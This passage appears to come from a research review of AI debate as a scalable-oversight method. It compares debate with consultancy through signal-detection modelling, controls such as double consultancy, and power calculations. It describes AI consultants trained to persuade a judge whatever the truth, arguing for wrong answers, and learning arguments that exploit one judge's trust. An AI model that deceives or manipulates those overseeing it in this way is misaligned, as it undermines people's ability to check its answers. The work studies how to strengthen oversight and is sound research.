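| Judge | Advisor | Task | Judge's solve rate | Advisor's solve rate | Debate advantage (macro-F1 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 65.2% | 73.7% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | Code | 59.0% | 67.7% | 1.4 |
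| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 52.0% | 65.2% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 28.8% | 60.5% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 12.5% | 62.5% | 14.0 |

The three large advantages are statistically significant, and the other two are indistinguishable from zero. The baseline is open consultancy, so these figures aren't comparable with the 9 or 22 points above. On the code problems, the advantage was larger for judges who were better at solving them. But the two judges on the logic problems, who could solve few of them, gained as much as the best code judge.

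### Floor and ceiling effects

The signal-detection model from the discussion of advisor trust shows how a gap can change even when the format's underlying effect stays the same. A more able judge learns more from the same arguments, which raises d, the judge's discernment. The table keeps b, the trust in a lone advisor, at 1 and assumes that both formats supply equally good evidence.

| Judge's discernment (d) | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy | Debate advantage |
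| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 57% | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

The formats differ only in trust, and the amount of trust is the same in every row, yet the advantage rises to about 10 points and then falls as d increases. At d = 0.3, the judge learns little from either format. At d = 2, the evidence is strong enough for the judge to reject 84% of wrong answers from consultants despite trusting them. Two experiments could therefore report gaps of 5 and 10 points even if the amount of trust was the same in both.

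Floor effects can't explain all of the trend in Khan and colleagues' experiment. If a weaker judge scores 62% with debate and a stronger one scores 76%, then with b fixed at 1, consultancy accuracy should rise from 57% to 67%, and debate's advantage from 4.5 points to about 9. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% with debate but only 54% with consultancy, an advantage of 22 points.

Extra trust is probably part of the reason. According to Arnesen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants in that experiment more than 90% of the time. With 90% agreement and a score of 54%, it would have been right about 94% of the time with honest consultants and 14% with dishonest ones. In the model, this corresponds to d of about 0.24 and b of about 1.3. Without the extra trust, the judge would score about 59% on the same evidence. By this rough estimate, trust explains about 5 of the 22 points,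 and weaker evidence in consultancy explains the rest. A more capable judge may not do much better if the consultant leaves out the decisive passage.

A gap that stays the same is also hard to interpret. Arnesen and colleagues split their questions by whether an early version of their debater picked the correct answer when it could choose. On the easier questions, the judge scored 82.5% with debate and 73.5% with consultancy. On the harder ones, it scored 65.7% and 56.7%, so the advantage was 9 points both times. If a fixed amount of trust caused the gap on the easier questions, the model predicts a gap of only about 5 points on the harder ones. Weaker evidence in consultancy fits the results better. For an unbiased judge, the scores imply that d was about 0.3 lower with consultancy on the easier questions and about 0.2 lower on the harder ones.

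### Ability, the advisor's lead and the hidden text

A judge can be at a disadvantage to the advisors because it is less capable or because it can't see the source. When GPT-4 Turbo judged copies of itself arguing about stories that only the copies could read, debate led consultancy by 22 points. Debate can therefore have a large advantage even when the advisors are no more capable than the judge.

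Advisors as capable as the judge helped little when they had no hidden text to draw on. In preliminary work, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten public benchmarks. The judge was less accurate than a single GPT-4 answering directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue persuasively. When stronger debaters also failed to help a weaker judge, the researchers suspected that the judge couldn't weigh arguments well enough. These trials compared debate with direct answers, so they measure how useful the advice was but not whether debate beat consultancy.

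Kenton and colleagues tested more levels of judge ability. The table shows how debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro affected each judge on tasks without a hidden text.

| Judge | Debate compared with no advice |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

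The researchers' explanation is that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had advisors no more capable than itself. If so, debate helps most when the judge can follow the arguments but couldn't have produced them. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy on these tasks therefore included results from judges that would do better with no advice.

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article itself rather than rely on debate or consultancy. This included Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than with no advice.

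The advisor's lead over the judge in solving problems is a poor predictor of the debate advantage. In the code experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate was 8.5 points higher than its judge's, and the debate advantage was 14.0 points. For gpt-oss-120B, the solve rate was 8.7 points higher, but the debate advantage was only 1.4 points. A better predictor was how much more accurately the critic could classify a proposed answer as right or wrong than the judge could after seeing only the answer. This difference was close to zero or slightly negative in the two pairings where debate didn't help.

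In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score with debate came within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect gained the critic's ability to spot wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, debate reduced the judges' approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely affected how often they rejected right ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a judge that is already as good as its critic will gain nothing from debate, however good both are. Five pairings on two tasks are too few to establish that, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

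The judges also differed in how they responded to the critic's objection. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of the sampled verdicts in the two versions of consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% in the two versions of debate. Qwen3-4B's rate also fell. Adding a critic seems to have led these two judges to summarize what the advisors said instead of checking the answer. The judges that benefited from debate still checked the answer in at least nine out of ten of the sampled verdicts.

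### People and models judging the same material

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same transcripts that their human judges had read, which makes the two kinds of judge easier to compare. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The model was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, whereas people judging debates were underconfident.

A developer could use only the verdicts in which the judge is confident. After finished debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold the researchers tried, with both human and GPT-4 Turbo judges. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in consultancy was unimpressive even among its most confident verdicts, so filtering by confidence wouldn't make consultancy reliable with that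 judge.

Pooling verdicts improved human judges' accuracy in both debate and consultancy, whereas repeated votes by GPT-4 Turbo had helped only in debate. Combining up to six human verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and consultancy remained less accurate. People may make more varied mistakes with a consultant than one model does on repeated readings. But each person also read a newly generated transcript, while the model reread the same one, so the variety may have come from the advisors.

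People and models may also find different arguments persuasive. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 a much stronger debater than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but when people judged debates and consultancies by the two models, the results were very similar for both. This fits the earlier suggestion that consultants tuned to a model judge are less effective against people.

Carro and colleagues used the same ten science and technology topics for human and model judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. People's accuracy rose about 16 points, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 gained less than 6 points, but it started at almost 85%. If both judges were unbiased, these gains correspond to increases in d of about 0.41 for people and 0.28 for GPT-5.2. The human gain is therefore roughly three times as large in percentage points but only about one and a half times as large in d. A ceiling effect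 can't explain Claude Sonnet 4's fall from a similar starting point, because a ceiling only limits gains.

The human judges' final accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so comparing the changes in accuracy gives debate an advantage of about 19 points. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would put the 95% interval for the 9-point difference at roughly −6 to 24 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate helps people than of the size of its advantage over consultancy.

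Voting in groups helped people in this experiment too. The accuracy of weighted votes by human groups rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate, but no method of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of the groups of models.

### Do better instructions close the gap?

Most tests of judge prompting can't answer this, because the researchers tried the change in only one format or didn't report the formats separately.

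| Change to the judge | Formats | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning before the verdict (Kenton and colleagues) | One overall finding in the text | No significant change, or lower accuracy |
| Up to six worked examples (Kenton and colleagues) | One overall finding in the text | No significant improvement |
| Two to four worked examples (Khan and colleagues) | Debate | GPT-4 Turbo gained up to 6 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse |
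| A simpler prompt (Elasky and colleagues) | Both | One debate advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points |
| A warning that the consultant may be wrong (Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues) | Consultancy, with no version lacking it | Unknown |

Kenton and colleagues were surprised that having the judge reason before its verdict didn't help. They suggest that if a weaker judge writes out its own reasoning, it may disregard better reasoning from the advisors. Khan and colleagues found a related result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to name the correct answer made it about as accurate as Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. They tested this only with debate.

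The simpler prompt is the clearest evidence that instructions can change the gap. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, it raised the consultancy score and left the debate score essentially unchanged, so debate's advantage fell by about 7 points. This may be because a critic's objection gives the judge something specific to check whatever the prompt says, while a judge with a lone advisor depends more on its instructions. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pairing. They also tried the simpler prompt with gpt-oss-20B, where debate still made no significant difference. They did not try it with the other three judges, so the large advantages on the logic problems were measured with only one prompt.

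Nobody seems to have measured the effect of warning judges about the advisor, since the model judges in the 2024 experiments always had a warning. In the signal-detection model, if a warning cut trust from 1 to 0.5 for a judge with d = 1, consultancy accuracy would rise from 74% to 81%, and debate's advantage would fall from 10 points to 3. If the warning instead turned the trust of 1 into equally strong distrust, accuracy would stay at 74%.

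### When a judge suits one format better

Training can give a judge a skill that it uses in only one of the formats being compared. For example, worked examples improved GPT-4 Turbo's judging of debates by 6 points. If a researcher added those points to its 76% with debate but kept the old consultancy score of 54%, debate's advantage would grow from 22 to 28 points, even though examples of consultancy might have raised the consultancy score just as much.

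Arnesen and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by fine-tuning one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and using it for both formats. They trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, using 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, partly to correct its tendency to agree with consultants. Before training, it had agreed with them 72% of the time.

The training overcorrected at first. The fine-tuned judge agreed with the earliest version of the consultant only 36% of the time. Accuracy with consultancy was about 68% throughout, which implies the judge was right about 54% of the time when this consultant was honest and 82% when it was dishonest. The judge had learned from human and GPT-4 Turbo consultants, and the new consultant was a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, so its arguments may have been weaker or unfamiliar. As the consultant trained against the judge,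 agreement rose to about 50%.

The early distrust probably had little effect on the comparison. In the signal-detection model, those figures correspond to d of about 0.5 and b of about −0.4. Removing the distrust would raise the score by only about 1 point, so most of the 9-point advantage would remain.

The training data is also imbalanced, though less visibly. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the judge saw only the consultant's first speech, paired with a verdict that a person had reached after the third. Arnesen and colleagues justify this by saying that extra rounds hadn't improved accuracy in earlier work. That was true of debate, but the model judges used by Khan and colleagues became more accurate over successive rounds of consultancy. The fine-tuned judge may therefore have learned consultancy from noisier examples than debate, which would inflate the debate advantage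 by an unknown amount.

Another test by Arnesen and colleagues suggests that consultancy results depend more on the choice of judge than debate results do. They had an untrained judge, GPT-4o, evaluate the same series of debaters and consultants. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Some consultants had apparently learned arguments that worked on the judge they trained against but not on GPT-4o.

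An untrained judge can also bias the comparison, because chat models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which can lower the consultancy score. A fairer test would train one judge for debate and another for consultancy, with equal data and effort, and compare the best score in each format.

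## What remains of the gap when the judge sees both sides in each format?

Most of debate's lead over consultancy disappears when the judge sees a case for both answers in each format, at least in the experiment that separated the steps most clearly. Arnesen and colleagues measured a debate advantage of 9 points, which shrank to 2 points when the judge read a case for each answer but no replies. Letting the advisors reply to each other made no detectable difference.

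### Two consultants in place of one

Arnesen and colleagues built two controls from ordinary consultancies, using the same consultant model and the same fine-tuned judge. In one, which they call ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses two separate consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and the researchers average the results.

Suppose the judge hears only the consultant who says Captain Oduya turned back for lack of fuel, and gives that answer 80%. In a separate session, with no memory of the first, the judge hears only the consultant who says, correctly, that the distress call was fake, and gives that answer 90%. The judge has agreed with both consultants, but averaging the two sessions gives the fuel answer (80 + 10) / 2 = 45% and the fake call 55%, so the combined verdict is correct.

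Combining the two consultancy sessions works only if the judge gives probabilities. If the judge had given verdicts instead, the sessions would have tied, and breaking every tie with a coin flip gives the same expected accuracy as a single consultancy.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Both are told to criticize the opposing answer, but they can only anticipate the arguments for it.

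| What the judge sees | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One consultancy | 68% | – | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultancies, judged separately and combined | 72% | 4 points | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Combining separate verdicts accounts for 4 of the 9 points, and seeing the two cases side by side accounts for another 3. The last 2 points are the difference between double consultancy and debate. Replies could have added at most those 2 points if nothing else had changed between the two formats, but the advisors' training had also changed.

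### Replies or training?

The accuracies in the table are averages over versions of the advisors saved at different stages of training. The debaters trained against an opponent, while the consultants trained alone to persuade the judge in single consultancy. The researchers reused these consultants for the other two forms.

As the advisors trained, judge accuracy rose by 4 points with debate and showed no upward trend with any form of consultancy. If debate's average of 77% lies near the middle of its rise, accuracy with debate went from about 75% to about 79%. By this rough estimate, debate and double consultancy were level before training, and the whole difference between them appeared during training.

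Arnesen and colleagues trained a second set of models to give only one speech each, and the results support this reading. Nobody can reply in a one-speech debate, so the judge sees the same kind of transcript as in one-speech double consultancy. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both formats. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. Replies can't explain this difference because there were none. Adding replies didn't help either, since the judge was as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech ones.

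The debaters seem to have learned to use more evidence. By the end of training, they quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Training against an opponent probably rewards evidence because an unsupported claim looks worse to a judge who can compare it with a well-supported one.

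Replies may help on the harder questions. Moving from double consultancy to debate added 3.7 points on those questions, more than either of the other steps, but only 0.3 on the easier ones. However, only about 147 of the 433 test questions counted as harder, so 3.7 points amounts to five or six questions. Training could also explain the gain.

### What does combining cancel?

The signal-detection model shows how combining two consultancies can help. When a consultant defends the correct answer, the judge's support for that answer is d + b + e₁, where d is the judge's discernment, b is trust in the advisor and e₁ is random noise. When the other consultant defends the wrong answer, the judge's support for that one is −d + b + e₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

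2d + e₁ − e₂

The subtraction removes trust, however large it was. Averaging the judge's two probabilities picks the same answer if the judge converts support into probability the same way for both answers.

With d = 1 and b = 1, a single consultancy scores 74%. If the errors are shared, so that whatever misleads the judge in one session pushes towards the same answer in the other, none of the noise averages out and the combined score is Φ(1), or 84%, the same as for an unbiased debate judge. If the errors are independent, averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √2 and the combined score rises to Φ(√2), or 92%.

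In the model, combined consultancy can therefore beat debate by 8 points simply because the judge gets two attempts at the question. A fair comparison would give the debate judge two attempts as well. Repeated attempts helped in practice when Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo vote several times on the same debate, and three votes were enough for most of the improvement.

The next table applies the model to experiments for which earlier sections estimated d and b. The two middle columns are predictions.

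| Judge and advisors | One consultancy | Combined, shared errors | Combined, independent errors | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration with d = 1 and b = 1 | 74% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| People judging human advisors, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo judging prompted models, 2024 | 54% | 59% | 63% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo judging trained models, 2024 | 68% | 69% | 76% | 77% |

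Only the last row can be compared with a measurement. Arnesen and colleagues found 72% with combined consultancy, about midway between the two predictions, so the errors in the two sessions were probably partly shared. Little of the 4-point gain can have come from the judge's trust in the two consultants cancelling out, because this judge hardly trusted consultants and agreed with them only 36% to 50% of the time. It was given the odds that a consultant was wrong, and was instructed to reject an answer if a consultant defending the truth would have had a stronger case.

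Most of the gain therefore came from averaging out noise. In this model, noise includes the judge's misreadings and luck in which passages a consultant found, so the result is compatible with the researchers' own explanation that combining helps when the evidence for one answer is much stronger than the evidence for the other.

The predictions for the other two experiments differ greatly. With the human advisors of 2023, combining two consultancies might have closed between 2 and all 10 points of debate's lead. With GPT-4 Turbo as an untrained judge, at least 13 of the 22 points would remain, even though that judge trusted consultants far more. These estimates are rough, but researchers could check some of them without generating new arguments. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both ran consultancies for both answers to each question, so anyone with the judges' probabilities could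 combine them.

None of these experiments had people judge double consultancies. The closest is the first study by Recchia and colleagues, in which some participants read arguments covering both answers that didn't reply to each other. But that study doesn't test double consultancy, because every participant also talked to a consultant afterwards.

### Do replies help in other experiments?

Other experiments with model judges also found little benefit from replies. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, debaters did not reply to each other until the second round, and model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds.

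Human judges may use replies more. None of the 16 who answered a survey during the trials said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said it would be useful to have more than three rounds. These answers are self-reports and don't measure accuracy. In 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater defending the correct answer had not responded adequately to the opponent. Finding no benefit from replies with weak debaters therefore doesn't rule out a benefit with better ones.

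Elasky and colleagues removed the replies from their debates about code and logic problems and kept only the critic's opening. In the pairings where debate helped, judges did just as well without the replies and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The critic in these experiments sees the proposed answer before speaking, so the opening already responds to that answer, and the judges in those pairings did not need the further argument.

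The same team also tested a version of double consultancy and found no significant benefit. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and debate remained about 12 points ahead. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, adding a second consultant lowered macro-F1 by almost 6 points (p = 0.003).

Elasky and colleagues used a different control from Arnesen and colleagues, who found a 7-point gain, so the two results may not conflict. In the Elasky study, each consultant produced and defended its own solution, and the judge ruled on each solution separately. Both consultants could be right, or wrong in the same way, so the judge did not necessarily hear an opposing case. Neither consultant had the job of finding fault with the other's solution. Double consultancy probably helps when the second consultant argues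 against the first.

Whether debate works better than cooperation may depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with cooperation, in which the same two advisors work through their disagreement together, step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisors, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with cooperation than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper attributes this to a weak judge finding it easier to check an agreed conclusion than to settle an argument, whereas a stronger judge learns from the conflict. The judge sees both advisors in each format, so these differences can't come from hearing only one side. However, the results come from a single pair of advisors, and two advisors who cooperate can agree on a falsehood if they share a mistaken belief, which is a risk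 that debate is meant to reduce.

### Matching the length and the questions

Debate might also lead because the judge reads more text, or because one format lets the judge ask questions and the other doesn't.

Khan and colleagues gave each consultant twice as many words as each debater, so the judge read the same amount in both formats but the advisors had unequal space. Kenton and colleagues gave every advisor the same number of words, which made debates twice as long as consultancies. Debate did better under both rules, so neither mismatch is likely to explain its lead.

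Double consultancy gives each answer as many speeches as it would get in a debate, so some of the 7-point gain over a single consultancy could come from the extra text. Arnesen and colleagues found no sign of this. Their judge was equally accurate with one-speech consultancies and with two-speech consultancies, where the second speech largely repeated the first.

Khan and colleagues gave their human judges the same questioning role in both formats. Debate led both when judges only read finished transcripts and when they asked questions themselves, so its lead doesn't depend on human judges being poor at questioning a consultant or on their being able to question two debaters.

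Model judges, however, read consultancies that included questions but debates that did not in the main comparison. On the larger set of 400 QuALITY questions, every model judge was less accurate when the researchers let a model question the debaters, so matching the formats this way would somewhat reduce debate's advantage. In preliminary tests on code problems, Elasky and colleagues found that questions had no significant effect.

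### Does rewarding the truth give a different ranking?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that researchers should compare formats by the agent score difference rather than by judge accuracy. This measures how much higher an advisor scores when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. It can also apply to a judge with no advisor, since an advisor rewarded for matching that judge's opinion would argue for whatever the judge already believed.

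On their 100 school mathematics problems, the judge was weaker than its advisors, some of which had a calculator. For the reported scores, the researchers replaced logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values. The formula they give then simplifies to:

agent score difference = 2 × (p_true − p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge gives the advisor's answer when the advisor argues for the correct answer, and p_false is the probability when the advisor argues for the wrong one. If advisors argue for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability on the correct answer is ½ + ½(p_true − p_false), or ½ plus a quarter of the score. The last column of the table lists this average.

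| Format | Agent score difference | Average probability on the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate also beats consultancy on this measure. In its squared-error form, the measure must rank formats in the same order as the judge's average probability on the correct answer under an even split, because one is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant. Assigned consultancy already tests much of what the benchmark is meant to capture. The two approaches can rank formats differently when researchers use logarithmic scoring, score verdicts only as right or wrong, or let advisors choose their answers.

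On the benchmark, debate leads consultancy by about 27 points after the conversion, but leads the unaided judge by only about 4. Most of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy comes from consultancy's poor results. The judge could solve many of these problems alone, and consultants talked it out of correct answers.

A one-sided argument without questions was nearly harmless, so the researchers conclude that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. But the drop could instead have come from a difference in instructions. The advisors who gave a single argument had the same instructions as the debaters, while the consultants were told that the correctness of their arguments didn't matter and that their sole goal was to convince the judge.

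The finding also conflicts with the hidden-story experiments, where model judges grew more accurate as the questioning of a consultant went on. A judge who knows nothing about a story can learn a lot from questions, while one who already has the right answer to a sum mainly risks switching to a wrong one.

The benchmark has no double consultancy, so it can't show how much of debate's score comes from the judge seeing both sides. It varied the number of turns and whether debaters spoke simultaneously, and neither made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that school mathematics may be too simple for extra turns to matter.

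### Crossing the format with a judge feature

The controls above change what the judge reads. To find out how much a feature of the judge contributes to the gap, researchers have to vary that feature in both formats. The simplest design has four cells: debate and consultancy, each with and without the feature. If D and C are the judge's accuracies with debate and consultancy, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the feature, then:

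interaction effect = (D₁ − C₁) − (D₀ − C₀)

Elasky and colleagues ran two such experiments together on their code problems. They kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts fixed and reran only the verdicts, using a smaller and a larger judge with two prompts. The original prompt required the judge to work through an example, treat the advisor's defence as biased and find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer. The simpler prompt omitted these instructions.

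| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Debate advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 points |

With the original prompt, switching to the larger judge cuts debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 to 3.3 points, an interaction effect of −10.7 points. Even if the two advantages were statistically independent, that change would be nearly five times its standard error. With the smaller judge, simplifying the prompt lowers the advantage by 6.7 points. Making both changes lowers it by about 12 points, less than the sum of the separate reductions, because each change removes some of the same weakness in the consultancy score. Debate scores differ by at most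 1.4 points across these conditions.

This is strong evidence that the judge can determine the size of the gap. The evidence is limited, however, because the larger judge is the same model as the advisors, and debate is meant for judges who are weaker than their advisors. In this experiment, debate's advantage was largest when the judge was weaker.

A fault that affects one format more than the other can look like an interaction. When the same researchers gave gpt-oss-20B the simpler prompt, its score as judge fell by 5.5 points with debate and 2.4 with consultancy. But it also followed the required answer format less often, and the share of debate verdicts that software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. At least part of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the judge's reasoning.

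Researchers also need to test the interaction between judge and format directly. A significant effect with one judge and a non-significant one with another doesn't show that the judges differ, though they may. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 6.3, and only the increase was significant. The two changes differ by 11.9 points. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 4.4 points for that difference if the two results are independent, so the judges probably did respond differently to debate.

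Testing a feature of judge design in combined consultancy too would help to show how the feature works. Suppose the feature is a warning that the advisor may be wrong. If the warning works only by lowering trust, it should change accuracy with one consultant but not in combined consultancy, where the judge's trust in the two consultants cancels out. A change in accuracy in combined consultancy would mean that the warning also affects how the judge weighs evidence.

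### How many judgments does this take?

Suppose accuracy is about 80% in every cell. A single verdict, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The interaction adds and subtracts four cell averages. With n independent judgments per cell, its variance is therefore 4 × 0.16 / n, and its standard error is 0.8 / √n.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a 5-point interaction:

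n = (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 2,000

That is about 8,000 judgments in total, four times the roughly 2,000 needed to detect a 5-point gap between debate and consultancy with one kind of judge.

The human experiment by Khan and colleagues varied both the format and whether the judge could ask questions, which made it in effect a two-by-two design. Its 953 judgments come to about 238 per cell, enough to detect an interaction of roughly 14 points. Debate led both with and without questions, which is good evidence that its lead survives the change but poor evidence that the lead stayed the same size.

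Using the same questions in all four cells can reduce the number of questions needed. Some questions are harder than others in every cell, and a paired analysis removes that shared variation. If results on the same question have the same correlation r between every pair of cells, the number needed is about 2,000 × (1 − r).

| Correlation (r) | Questions needed, each judged in all four cells |
| --- | --- |
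| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 200 |

Pairing can help a great deal with model judges, because researchers can show them the same transcript twice and change only the prompt, the order or the verification labels. If a judge is 80% accurate under both conditions and its two results match on 97% of questions, the correlation r is about 0.9. A change that affects many verdicts will lower r, but its effect may also be larger and easier to detect. Pairing helps less with features that alter the conversation itself, such as letting the judge ask questions, because they require new transcripts.

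People remember what they have read, so the same person can't judge a story in all four cells. Researchers can still give the same question to different people, but then the judgments share only the question's difficulty, and r is probably low. Suitable questions are also scarce. After strict filtering, Khan and colleagues had 200 left for all their human experiments. Ten people per question in each cell would give 2,000 judgments per cell, but they wouldn't be independent. Extra judges average out personal mistakes, but only more questions can average out differences between questions in how much the feature helps.
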